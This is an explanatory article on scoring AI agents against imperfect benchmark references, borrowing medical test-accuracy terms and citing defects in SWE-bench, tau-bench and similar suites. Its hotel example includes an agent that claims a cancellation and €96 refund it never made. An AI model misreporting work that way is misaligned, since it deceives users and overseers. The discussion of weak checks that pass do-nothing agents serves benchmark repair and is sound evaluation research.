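# Evaluating AI agents when the reference answers are themselves imperfect

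## How agents are scored, and what medicine calls an imperfect reference standard

An AI agent is a system that works on a task through a series of actions, such as calling software tools, clicking through web pages or editing files, and chooses each action based on the result of the last one. Developers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with an environment to act in and a way to decide whether an attempt succeeded. That decision nearly always depends on a reference, meaning whatever the benchmark treats as correct. The reference may be a recorded sequence of actions, an expected state of a database, a set of software tests or a model answer. References contain mistakes, and even a correct one may describe only one of several good ways to do the task, so the share of attempts that pass a benchmark can differ from the share that accomplished the task.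 Doctors have long had the same problem with diagnostic tests, and medical statisticians have developed terms and methods for dealing with it.

### One task, three attempts

Suppose a hotel guest asks a support agent to cancel booking H-204 and say how much money they will get back. The guest paid €120 and the hotel keeps a 20% fee, so the right refund is €96. The agent has tools to find a booking, read the policy, cancel a booking and issue a refund. The request, the tools, the starting records and the criterion for success together make up a task. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the messages, the tool calls and what the tools returned.

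Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The checker, which Anthropic calls a "grader", is the rule, test suite or AI judge that compares an attempt with the reference and returns pass or fail.

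A benchmark developer has solved the hotel task once by finding the booking, reading the policy, cancelling the booking, refunding €96 and replying. The recording of these steps is the reference trajectory. Agents then make three attempts at the same task.

- Attempt A reads the policy before it finds the booking, and otherwise follows the recording.
- Attempt B follows the recording but also looks up the guest's profile.
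- Attempt C finds the booking, reads the policy, and replies that the cancellation has gone through and €96 is on its way. It never calls the cancelling or the refunding tool.

A and B did the job and C did not. Six simple checkers, all explained below, disagree about them:

| Checker | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict trajectory match | fail | fail | fail |
| Unordered match | pass | fail | fail |
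| Superset match | pass | pass | fail |
| Subset match | pass | fail | pass |
| End state of the database | pass | pass | fail |
| Reply contains "96" | pass | pass | pass |

### What a checker compares

The most literal checkers compare the agent's steps with the reference trajectory. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, offers four versions in its open-source package agentevals. Strict matching requires the same tool calls in the same order, though the wording of messages may differ. Unordered matching requires the same calls in any order. Superset matching requires every call in the reference and allows extra ones, while subset matching allows only calls in the reference but doesn't require all of them. By default, two calls match only if their arguments are also the same, so a refund of €100 would not match one of €96.

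Strict matching suits jobs where the order of calls is a rule, such as reading the policy before authorising a payment. LangChain recommends subset matching for catching needless calls, but it is not enough on its own. Attempt C in the table passes because the few calls it made are all in the recording.

A trajectory match can also give a partial score instead of a pass or fail. *ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a radiology viewer, attaches a reference trajectory to every task and compares tool calls without regard to order, since a radiological workflow can be valid in several orders. It uses F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's calls that the agent made. On the hotel task, Attempt B would get 0.89 and Attempt C 0.67, which is rather high for an attempt that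 did nothing for the guest. In ABRA, this planning score carries only a fifth of the total weight, and the outcome carries half.

According to *DynSTEER* (2026), most trajectory evaluators still rely on a single reference path, although open environments often allow several. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes harmless departures from the path, such as opening the support ticket first, skipping a redundant profile lookup, or repeating a read after a temporary error.

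End-state checkers avoid this by ignoring the steps the agent took. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had a language model play the customer of a shop or an airline while the agent worked on the company's database. They compared the final database with an annotated goal state, and also required the reply to contain any figure the customer needed. On the hotel task, the booking must be cancelled, the €96 refund must exist, nothing else may have changed, and "96" must appear in the reply. This method still depends on a recorded solution. As *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains, a gold sequence of tool calls produces the goal state, so an annotator's mistake in that sequence carries over into the goal.

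The successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), lets each task draw on five criteria: the database comparison, assertions about particular conditions in the final state, assertions in plain language about the conversation, the required information in the reply, and a check that certain actions occurred. Its telephone-support tasks use only assertions about the final state, such as that the customer's line is connected. Such assertions can miss errors that a comparison of the whole database would catch. For example, an assertion that H-204 is cancelled and refunded would pass an agent that also cancelled the guest's other booking. Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, was still incorporating users' fixes to existing tasks in its τ³-Bench release of March 2026.

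The same idea extends from databases to whole computers. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, uses task-specific scripts to read the final state of a virtual machine and its applications.

Programming tasks have to be scored differently, because two people can fix the same fault with quite different code. Suppose the hotel's own software wrongly refunds the full €120 and the agent has to fix it. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes tasks of this sort from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a problem report that a human programmer resolved with a pull request, a package of proposed changes to the code. As OpenAI explained in 2024 when it introduced SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version, the pull request supplies both the human's repair, often called the gold patch, and tests that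 fail before the repair and pass after it. Other tests, which pass both before and after the repair, check that the agent's change hasn't broken the rest of the program.

The agent gets the report and the old code but never sees the tests. It succeeds only if every test passes, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Programmers wrote those tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can be too strict for anyone else's change, as OpenAI noted in July 2026.

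Some tasks end in a short answer. If the guest had only asked how much a cancellation would refund, a checker could compare the reply with "€96". GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, scores agents this way. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish whole-string matching, where the reply must equal the reference text, from substring matching, where the reference text can appear anywhere in the reply. Whole-string matching rejects "ninety-six euros" unless someone has listed that wording. Substring matching, shown in the last row of the table, passes all three attempts, including the one whose reply is false.

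Finally, a language model can do the comparing, usually by following a rubric (a written list of criteria). A typical prompt from *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for testing such judges, gives the AI judge the task description and the trajectory and tells it to return PASS or FAIL based on these alone, with FAIL if any requirement is unmet. The prompt contains no model answer, so the rubric and the judge's interpretation of it serve as the reference. LangChain's package supports judging with or without a reference trajectory.

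AI judges work well for qualities that rules assess badly. In a sample refund task from an Anthropic guide, a judge decides whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and showed empathy, while code confirms that the ticket is closed, the refund exists and the agent verified the customer's identity. Anthropic warns that a judge's verdicts can vary from run to run and that developers have to calibrate it against human graders. *AgencyBench* (2026) uses scripts wherever the result is objectively verifiable and AI judges for matters like the look of a game. When the judges were compared with human graders on 50 tasks, their ratings agreed at a kappa of 0.93, where kappa is agreement corrected for chance and 1 is perfect.

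Real benchmarks mix these methods. According to Zhu and colleagues, WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, uses whole-string matching, substring matching, an AI judge and state comparison. Whatever the mix, they ask for outcome validity, which means that an agent gets a positive result if and only if it succeeds at the task. A checker can violate this by failing real successes or by passing real failures, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which is happening.

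### The medical vocabulary

Medicine treats the two directions separately. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how well a new rapid swab for an infection works. The swab is the index test, the test under evaluation. Researchers give it to a group of people and compare its results with those of a reference standard. *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a continuous index test* (Stahlmann, Kellerhuis and colleagues, 2025) defines a reference standard as the "best available method" for establishing whether someone has the condition. Prevalence is the share of the group who have the condition.

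The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reserves the term "gold standard" for a reference standard that produces no false positives or false negatives. Any other reference standard is imperfect, and using it biases the estimated accuracy of the index test, which is the test being evaluated. AI researchers use "gold" much more loosely. A gold patch or gold trajectory is the solution stored in the benchmark, and calling it gold doesn't show that it is free of errors.

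A two-by-two table is enough to compare a checker's verdicts with what really happened. As an example with invented numbers, suppose agents attempt 200 hotel cancellations, a checker judges each attempt, and careful reviewers then establish the true outcome of each.

| | Really succeeded | Really failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker passed it | 102 | 8 | 110 |
| Checker failed it | 18 | 72 | 90 |
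| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly positive cases that the test marks positive. A positive case here is a real success, so the first column gives a sensitivity of 102 of 120, or 85%. Specificity (Sp) is the share of truly negative cases that the test marks negative, which is 72 of 80, or 90%, in the second column. The 18 successes marked as failures are false negatives, and the 8 failures marked as successes are false positives. The prevalence, in the bottom row, is the true success rate, θ = 120/200 = 60%. A benchmark would publish the observed success rate from the right-hand column, p = 110/200 = 55%.

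The table contains two error rates that are easy to confuse. The checker rejected 15% of the real successes (18 of 120), and 20% of its "fail" verdicts were wrong (18 of 90). Someone who reviews the attempts marked "fail" and counts the mistakes will get the 20% rate, but one minus the sensitivity is the 15% rate.

The column headings also depend on somebody knowing the truth. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explicitly treat human judgement as the truth and assume that people either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. For a hotel refund, reviewers who replay the trajectory and inspect the database probably come close to knowing the truth. Treating human judgement as the truth is a much bigger assumption for a research report or the look of a web page.

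### Measuring the agent and measuring the judge

The table serves two different questions, and it is easy to confuse them because the same AI judge can turn up in both.

One question is how good the agent is. Answering it is like estimating what share of a town has an infection when the only available test is an imperfect swab. The agent's attempts correspond to the people tested, real success to the infection, the checker with its built-in reference to the swab, and the true success rate to the prevalence. The swab's sensitivity and specificity matter only because they are needed to convert the share of positive results into a prevalence. Lee and colleagues describe the scoring of AI systems in these terms. They use θ for true accuracy and p for the probability that the judge marks a response correct, and they relate the two through the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *Efficient Inference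 for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies the resulting estimator as the classic one for prevalence under measurement error, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

The other question is how good a judge or monitor is. Here the judge or monitor is the index test, the benchmark's labels are the reference standard, and the results of interest are sensitivity and specificity. *ATBench* (2026), for example, tests guard models, which read an agent's trajectory and classify it as safe or unsafe, by scoring their answers against labels. "Positive" here means unsafe, so sensitivity (which machine-learning papers call recall) is the share of unsafe trajectories that the guard model flags. If some labels are wrong, the measured sensitivity is wrong too.

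Strict matching marks Attempt A as a failure, although the guest got the cancellation and the money. When a developer is measuring the agent, the faulty reference is part of the test, and this verdict lowers the agent's score. When a developer is testing a new AI judge against the strict matcher's stored verdicts, the faulty reference is the standard for evaluating the test itself. The judge then loses credit for correctly passing Attempt A, because it disagrees with the label.

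*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) shows how much measured accuracy can depend on the reference standard. People who labelled medical images without AI help scored 60.4% against the dataset's original labels and 78.4% against an independent reference standard. Part of that rise is an artefact of class imbalance. The independent standard covered only the 27 unambiguous cases, 21 of one class and 6 of the other, so choosing the more common class every time would score 77.8%. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this imbalance, and it still rose from 60.4% to 76.4%. Some of the remaining gain may come from leaving out the ambiguous images.

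A single project often has to answer both questions in sequence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers into similar and not similar. It first measured GPT-5.4's accuracy on 164 pairs with trusted labels. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The paper then used those two figures to estimate how common similar pairs were among 65,704 that nobody had labelled by hand. A set of cases with trusted labels, like the 164 pairs, is called a calibration set. In medical terms, the calibration labels are the reference standard for a checker, and the benchmark's own reference is part of the test.

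Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe several families of methods for cases where no gold standard exists. Correction methods use the known error rates of the imperfect standard to adjust the result algebraically. Composite reference standards combine several imperfect tests by a rule fixed in advance. Latent class models treat the truth as unobserved and estimate it, along with every test's error rates, from how the tests agree and disagree.

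## How a reference can be wrong, and how it can be repaired

People who run benchmarks can often open a task, find out why a verdict was wrong and correct it, whereas a statistician working with a medical test usually has to accept its errors and estimate how often they occur.

Many errors begin with the way people write tasks. An author solves the task once, and the solution contains choices that seem too obvious to mention. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, call this solution fixation, and use it to explain why so many errors survive expert review. Other errors are ordinary slips. The resulting defects fall into four kinds, which affect the verdicts differently:

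| Defect | Example | Fails good work | Passes bad work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference is incomplete | Tests need a function name that the prompt never gives | yes | no |
| The reference requires more than the task asked | Tests cover three faults, the prompt describes one | yes | no |
| The reference is mistaken | The expected total includes cancelled flights | yes | yes |
| The check is too weak | Doing nothing counts as success | no | yes |

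### References that reject good work

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers declare what kind of value a variable holds. The complaint became a task in SWE-bench Verified. The original fix added a function called get_annotation, and the test file imports that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the problem report. An agent can fix pyreverse correctly without adding a function of that name, but then the import fails and none of the tests in the file can run. OpenAI calls tests like these "narrow" because they enforce details of one implementation.

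Some agents pass narrow tests anyway. The tests for one task from the web framework Django require a parameter named edit_only, which the prompt doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that edit_only was added around version 4.1. A test like this partly measures whether a model's training data included the project's later history.

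A scorer can also reject an acceptable answer because of its formatting. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) describes a tax question from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, with a reference answer of $259,487. The scorer accepts anything within about 10% of the reference, but it rejected a model's answer of $259,487.13 because it deletes decimal points before parsing the number and so compared 25,948,713 with the reference. During the construction of *DetourBench* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents work, exact string matching treated different citation formats as different answers and produced 38 false negatives in 61 inspected attempts.

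The SymPy task in SWE-bench Verified is defective in another way, because its tests cover faults that its description doesn't mention. SymPy is a Python library for algebra, and its function nthroot_mod looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The description reports only that the function misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, for example when a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. The pull request behind the task fixed this fault and two others, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. It calls these tests "wide".

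An agent can complete the pylint task as requested but fail because it used a different method from the reference. It can also complete the SymPy task as requested but fail because the tests also check for work that wasn't requested. Both references add a condition that isn't in the task. An extra condition can turn a pass into a fail but can't turn a fail into a pass, so both defects cause only false negatives.

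### References that are mistaken

A wrong reference answer can fail a correct agent and pass an incorrect one. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, describe a case from τ²-Bench, which they list under its retail tasks although it concerns flights. A user wants to cancel two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost in total. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent answers $708. It also makes all five expected tool calls and leaves the database in the expected state, but the benchmark fails it because the reply must contain "1628". That figure includes $920 for the reservations the user asked to cancel, so an agent that mistakenly counted them would have passed.

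SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, contains tests that pass only if the code has a bug. They come from flipt, an open-source program for switching software features on and off. Its rules can check whether a value "is one of" a list or "is not one of" it. The developers at first made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". They later fixed this, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the fix. One test checks whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4. The right answer is true, but the test requires false, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

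When a program computes the reference answers, one mistake can affect many tasks. In RuleArena Tax, models work out how much tax someone owes. On one line of the form, the taxpayer has to subtract one figure from another and enter zero if the result is negative. Xiao and Cai found that the reference program doesn't replace negative results with zero on this line. In one case it carries −$1,090 forward and calculates a refund of $387, when the taxpayer owes $703. Correcting the mistake changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

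Running a reference program again won't reveal such a mistake, because the program will produce the same answers. Even a correct answer doesn't prove that the program is sound. In another tax case, from DeonticBench, the law allows one $2,000 exemption for a taxpayer, Alice, and another for her father, Bob. The reference program counts Bob twice and omits Alice, but still gets the correct total of $4,000. Anyone who reused that program to explain the law or train a model would pass on the error.

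### Checks that pass bad work

In another τ²-Bench task, a user asks a shop's agent to return two orders. The agent transfers the user to a human without calling the return tool. The expected end state is an unchanged database, and no other criterion requires a return, so the attempt passes. Vaghasiya and colleagues count this as a false positive. They don't explain why the expected end state contains no returns. If the shop's policy allowed the returns, someone annotated the wrong end state, and the task has a mistaken reference as well as a weak check.

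An unchanged database can be the right goal, for instance when company policy forbids what the customer wants, but an agent that does nothing also reaches it. According to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the benchmark checklist by Zhu and colleagues, a do-nothing agent counts as correct on 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench. The same benchmark can have both weak checks and narrow tests. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), the conference version of the checklist paper, points out that SWE-bench Verified has too few tests to catch some wrong repairs.

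A weak check may cover only part of the task. TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, includes a task in which the agent must tell several managers the total cost of their equipment and whether their budget covers it. Xiao and Cai fed prepared replies to the official scorer, which gave full credit to replies with the right totals even when they omitted or reversed the verdict on the budget. A scheduling task in WorkArena++, a benchmark of office work, allows at most one hour between consecutive requests, but its checker allows 24 hours and accepted a schedule with a two-hour gap. Xiao and Cai wrote these replies and schedules themselves, so their tests don't measure how often agents make such mistakes.

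### Correcting a single task

The simplest repair is to correct the faulty entry. Replacing 1628 with 708 takes a moment, and the developer can then rescore all the old attempts because the agents' task hasn't changed. Other repairs take more work. The SymPy task becomes fair if someone either deletes the tests for the two unmentioned faults or adds those faults to the description. The old attempts remain usable if the tests are deleted, but if the description changes, every agent has to attempt the task again. Xiao and Cai separate these two kinds of correction in their published revisions.

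Changing the prompt can also create a new defect. SWE-Bench Pro adds a requirements section to each problem report, giving details of the original fix that the tests depend on. This protects agents from tests like pylint's, though it reveals part of the solution. Some of these sections also list details that no test checks, so an agent can ignore them and still pass. In those cases, the change replaces a possible false negative with a possible false positive.

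Sometimes the developer has no correct answer to replace a faulty one with. In PolicyGuardBench, a system reads a written policy and a summary of an agent's actions, then judges whether the agent broke the policy. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of records with identical inputs and conflicting labels. A deterministic system that sees only the input can't match both labels, and the input doesn't show which one is right. The summaries may have omitted a detail that distinguished the cases. Unless someone recovers that detail, the developer can only mark these records as unresolved or remove them.

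### Accepting more than one path

A developer who scores trajectories can correct incomplete references more generally by accepting more than one path. The easiest way is unordered matching, which passes Attempt A in the hotel example but still fails Attempt B for looking up the guest's profile. It would also pass an agent that issued the refund before reading the policy, so it suits only tasks where order doesn't matter.

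A more careful method is to write down the acceptable paths. *CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) describes each task with a deterministic finite automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows, where each arrow stands for one tool call with particular arguments. Any route along the arrows from the start to a final state is acceptable. A call that changes nothing, such as a lookup, is an arrow that leads back to the same state, and CORE drops these calls before it compares paths. If the agent makes a call that has no arrow from the current state, CORE records the call as harmful and keeps the automaton in that state, so later valid calls still count.

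CORE then compares the shortened path x with every acceptable path y that contains no loops or harmful calls. LD is the smallest number of single-call insertions, deletions and replacements that turns x into y, and |x| and |y| are the numbers of calls. The score for each comparison is

path correctness = 1 − 2·LD / (|x| + |y| + LD),

and the agent keeps its best score.

Suppose the hotel's automaton requires the agent to read the policy, cancel and refund, in that order, and treats all other lookups as loops. Attempts A and B shorten to these three calls and score 1. Attempt C read the policy but neither cancelled nor refunded, so it is two edits away from the acceptable path and scores 1 − 4/(1 + 3 + 2) = 0.33. Suppose another agent tries to cancel before reading the policy, then makes the three required calls in order. Its path has four calls and is one edit away, so it scores 1 − 2/(4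 + 3 + 1) = 0.75.

One of that agent's four calls was harmful, so its harmful-call rate is 0.25. CORE's "prefix criticality" also considers timing, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. With the weighting parameter set to 0.5, this agent scores 0.47, and it would have scored 0.93 if the harmful call had come last.

This method takes more work, and it solves the problem only for paths the designer thought of. Suppose the hotel also has a tool that cancels and refunds in one step, but the designer left it out of the automaton. An agent that uses it has served the guest well, but CORE reports a harmful call and an unfinished task. A wrong amount in an acceptable path would cause the same errors as a wrong amount in a single recording.

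DynSTEER saves some of this work by having a language model write several plans for the task. A program discards plans that name unavailable tools or contain circular dependencies. It then keeps only the milestones, and the order between them, that appear in a majority of the remaining plans, for example in at least three out of five. An agent may take any steps between milestones. This allows many more routes than a single recording, but if most of the plans contain the same unnecessary step, that step becomes a requirement. The method also uses AI judges to score much of what happens along the way, so their errors affect the result.

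### Checking conditions on the result

Another repair is to check conditions on the result and ignore the path the agent took to it. In Vaghasiya and colleagues' own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, fixed rules check after each turn of the conversation whether, for instance, a file exists, a database record has changed or a calendar contains the new event. If any required condition fails, the task can't pass. An AI judge assesses only what such rules can't express, such as whether the agent explained the outcome properly, and it can't overrule a failed condition. In the shop example, requiring both returns to exist would have failed the agent that transferred the user.

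Tool-Veritas also lets an agent correct a failed tool call within set limits. It reports first-attempt success separately from success after a correction, whereas a check of the final state would normally count the two together.

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran six models on 70 tasks and compared the benchmark's 420 verdicts with expert judgements of the trajectories. The verdicts matched in 401 cases (95.5%), and in the other 19 the benchmark was too strict. It passed 346 of the 365 attempts that the experts judged successful, a sensitivity of 94.8%. It failed all 55 attempts that the experts judged to be failures, so its measured specificity was 100%.

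The specificity figure is less certain than it looks. Even if the 55 failures were independent, seeing no errors would be compatible with a false-positive rate of about 5%. They weren't fully independent, because all the models faced the same tasks. Of the 55 failures, 29 came from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a weak model's failures may be easier to detect than a strong model's. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that the 95.5% is not directly comparable with the agreement rates they report for other benchmarks, which used different tasks and models. The results are good evidence that the design can work, at least on tasks written for it.

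Someone still has to choose the right conditions for each task. Choosing too few makes the check weak, and copying too much of the expected state makes it narrow. Vaghasiya and colleagues found narrow checks in BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. Its checker compared whole objects although only some fields mattered to the task, and it failed agents over differences in punctuation.

The environment also has to work. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) checked whether 34 tools from four agent benchmarks made their advertised changes. In MedAgentBench, which simulates electronic patient records, the tool path for writing to the record changed nothing. A comparison of final states would find the same record whether the agent had entered the right prescription, the wrong one or none.

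### What the end state leaves out

A checker that examines only the end state gives the same verdict to every trajectory that reaches that state. This avoids penalizing valid alternative trajectories, but the verdict contains no information about which trajectory the agent took.

Michelakis and colleagues describe an agent that transfers money wrongly and then reverses the transfer. The final balance is correct, but if the connection had failed between the two calls, the money would have stayed in the wrong place. They also describe a farm robot whose moisture sensor reports only whether a plant has had water. The robot may briefly overwater the plant, and the final reading will be the same as if it had given the right amount. Such unsafe routes to correct outcomes matter most when a benchmark is supposed to measure safety.

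For some tasks, whether an answer is correct depends partly on how the agent reached it. *GroundEval* (2026) argues that an answer can be true and still invalid if the agent couldn't have reached it within the task's limits on access, time and cause, so it treats the path to the evidence as part of the answer. Suppose an auditor asks what a company knew on 1 March, and an agent gives the right answer after reading a file from April. A checker that compares only the answer with the reference will pass it.

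The end state also doesn't show how much effort an agent wasted. *DetourBench* builds tasks small enough for a program to search every possible sequence of actions and find the shortest one that succeeds. In one software task the minimum was 15 actions. All five models succeeded on all three attempts, but their averages ranged from 17.0 to 21.7 actions. Neither the model with the lowest average nor the one with the highest made any repeated or invalid calls, but the one with the highest followed up more leads that turned out to be irrelevant.

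Attempts can fail in very different ways and still get the same score. In a freight task that takes at least 20 actions, six failed attempts would all get zero from an ordinary checker. Two agents gave up one action short of the goal, three used up their allowance with one to three actions to go, and the sixth committed to a wrong plan that it couldn't undo. A developer would want to fix these agents in different ways.

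DetourBench's minimum is a demanding standard because the search is given the right record in advance, even when several are similar. Some of an agent's extra actions may be reasonable efforts to identify that record. DetourBench also selected most of its tasks partly because they showed differences between models, so the results don't indicate how common such differences are. Still, using a minimum avoids a weakness in CORE's efficiency score, which divides the length of an acceptable path by the number of calls the agent made. CORE uses the longest acceptable path that is no longer than the agent's own, so the standard changes with the agent's behaviour, and an agent that finds a shorter route than any listed gets no efficiency score.

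An evaluation can measure how an agent reached its result, as well as whether the result is correct, without requiring a single recorded path. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025), for instance, scores efficiency, hallucination and adaptivity separately from final accuracy. A developer who only wants to know how often guests get their refund doesn't need these extra measures.

### Searching for defects automatically

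Expert reviewers miss many defects, so several groups have built auditors based on language models. BenchGuard, by Tu and colleagues, prompts a model to look for contradictions among a task's instruction, reference solution, scoring script and environment.

In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, the instruction specifies one heart-recording file, but the reference solution reads another. In another, the agent must list drugs in SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule's structure as a line of text, but the scoring script checks for drug names such as "Foscarnet". The parts of each task look reasonable on their own, and both tasks had passed several rounds of human review. The benchmark's authors confirmed 12 defects that BenchGuard had found.

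A sample of 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench provided a more independent test, because experts had already revised 17 of them. Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 separate issues. The best single model exactly identified 13, and five models between them identified 20. All five models also flagged a problem that the experts hadn't annotated, a reference solution that silently removed two samples not mentioned in the instruction.

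Auditing all 50 tasks cost less than $15 in model fees, but the five models produced 383 findings, including repeats, that someone has to check. Tu and colleagues sorted through the 272 that didn't match the experts' revisions in under an hour and were left with five groups of possible new defects. They regard BenchGuard's findings as material for expert review, and its confidence scores aren't calibrated.

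*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar auditor, ABA, which can inspect files and run commands. ABA flagged both the pylint and the SymPy task as seriously defective, without access to OpenAI's post about them. It can work from the task files alone or also read recordings of agents' attempts. On average, it rated only 53% of the serious issues it found with recordings as serious when it had just the files. Such an audit is therefore more useful after agents have tried the benchmark, but running them adds to the cost.

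These auditors also make mistakes. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, proposed corrections for 21 issues that Wang and colleagues could compare with ABA's results. ABA had fully identified 14 of them and partly identified three more. When people reviewed 56 of the serious findings ABA had made from task files, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. Deleting every task that ABA flagged would therefore remove some sound tasks and leave some broken ones.

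COBA, the auditor in the *AgentSuite* platform, checks for mismatches among the user's request, the tools, the expected answer and the scoring. It uses fixed rules to catch contradictions with a definite form, and AI review for questions of meaning.

For a few tasks, a mathematical proof can replace the auditor's opinion. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write software together with a proof that it meets its specifications, which are exact statements of what the code must do. The proofs are written in the language Lean, and a computer checks them. If a task is defective, the agent can instead submit a proof that the reference code violates the specifications, that no program could satisfy one of them, or that several of them can't all be true together.

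For example, one specification might require the hotel to refund exactly 80% of every booking, and another might forbid refunds below €100. A program can satisfy either one alone, but not both for a €120 booking, where an 80% refund is €96. Reviewers can't dispute a conflict that has been proved. During the construction of Vero, this procedure uncovered several errors that manual review had missed.

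However, a consistent specification can still be wrong. If a specification required "is not one of" to give the same result as "is one of", as flipt's tests do, a program could satisfy it and the audit would find no contradiction. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't establish whether a specification has the right meaning, and they reviewed all of theirs by hand.

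## How reference errors distort a measured score

In the table of 200 hotel cancellations, the checker passed 110 attempts: 102 of the 120 real successes and 8 of the 80 real failures. As shares of all attempts, that is 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.55. The same sum works for any checker. A share θ of the attempts really succeed, and the checker passes a share Se of those. The remaining 1 − θ really fail, and it passes a share 1 − Sp of those. The observed success rate is therefore

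p = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ).

*The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) uses this equation for the share of patients who test positive. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses it for the share of answers that an AI judge marks correct.

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)·θ, which is a straight line. An agent that always fails still scores 1 − Sp, and a perfect agent scores only Se. For the hotel checker, with Se = 0.85 and Sp = 0.90, every 100 attempts come out as follows:

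| Real successes | Successes passed | Failures passed | Observed score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10% | +10 |
| 20 | 17 | 8 | 25% | +5 |
| 40 | 34 | 6 | 40% | 0 |
| 60 | 51 | 4 | 55% | −5 |
| 80 | 68 | 2 | 70% | −10 |
| 100 | 85 | 0 | 85% | −15 |

The score is exactly right when the false positives and false negatives are equally numerous, that is, when (1 − Sp)(1 − θ) = (1 − Se)θ. Solving for θ gives

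θ = (1 − Sp) / ((1 − Se) + (1 − Sp)),

which is 0.10/0.25 = 40% here. At that point 12 of every 100 verdicts are wrong, six in each direction, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual verdicts are correct. Below 40% the checker flatters agents, and above 40% it penalizes them. A benchmark can therefore start out too generous and become too harsh as agents improve, without anyone changing it.

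The crossing point, where the measured score equals the true accuracy, can lie almost anywhere. Lee and colleagues illustrate the bias with a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones. Its scores are too high for every model with a true accuracy below 75%. In the extreme case, a judge that accepts every answer gives every model a score of 100%, regardless of the model's true accuracy.

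Two checkers can also err in opposite directions on the same attempts. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts review 1,302 trajectories of web agents. On WebArena, the experts judged 55.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts successful. The agent scored 30.8% under the benchmark's own rules and 64.1% under an AI judge based on GPT-4o. For instance, the rules rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because the reference was only the park's name. Across all five benchmarks in the study, the official rules passed 55.9% of the attempts that the experts judged successful. If that rate stayed the same, a perfect agent would score about 56%.

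### Smaller gaps between agents

If a checker has the same error rates for agents A and B, the constant 1 − Sp cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

p_A − p_B = (Se + Sp − 1)(θ_A − θ_B).

Medical statisticians call the factor Se + Sp − 1 Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a test whose results are unrelated to the truth. The hotel checker has an index of 0.75, so a true lead of 20 points appears as 15. The better agent still comes first, but its lead is harder to distinguish from chance. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so a developer needs roughly 1.8 times (1/0.75²) as many attempts as with a perfect checker to detect the same true lead. With an index of 0.5, the developer would need about four times as many.

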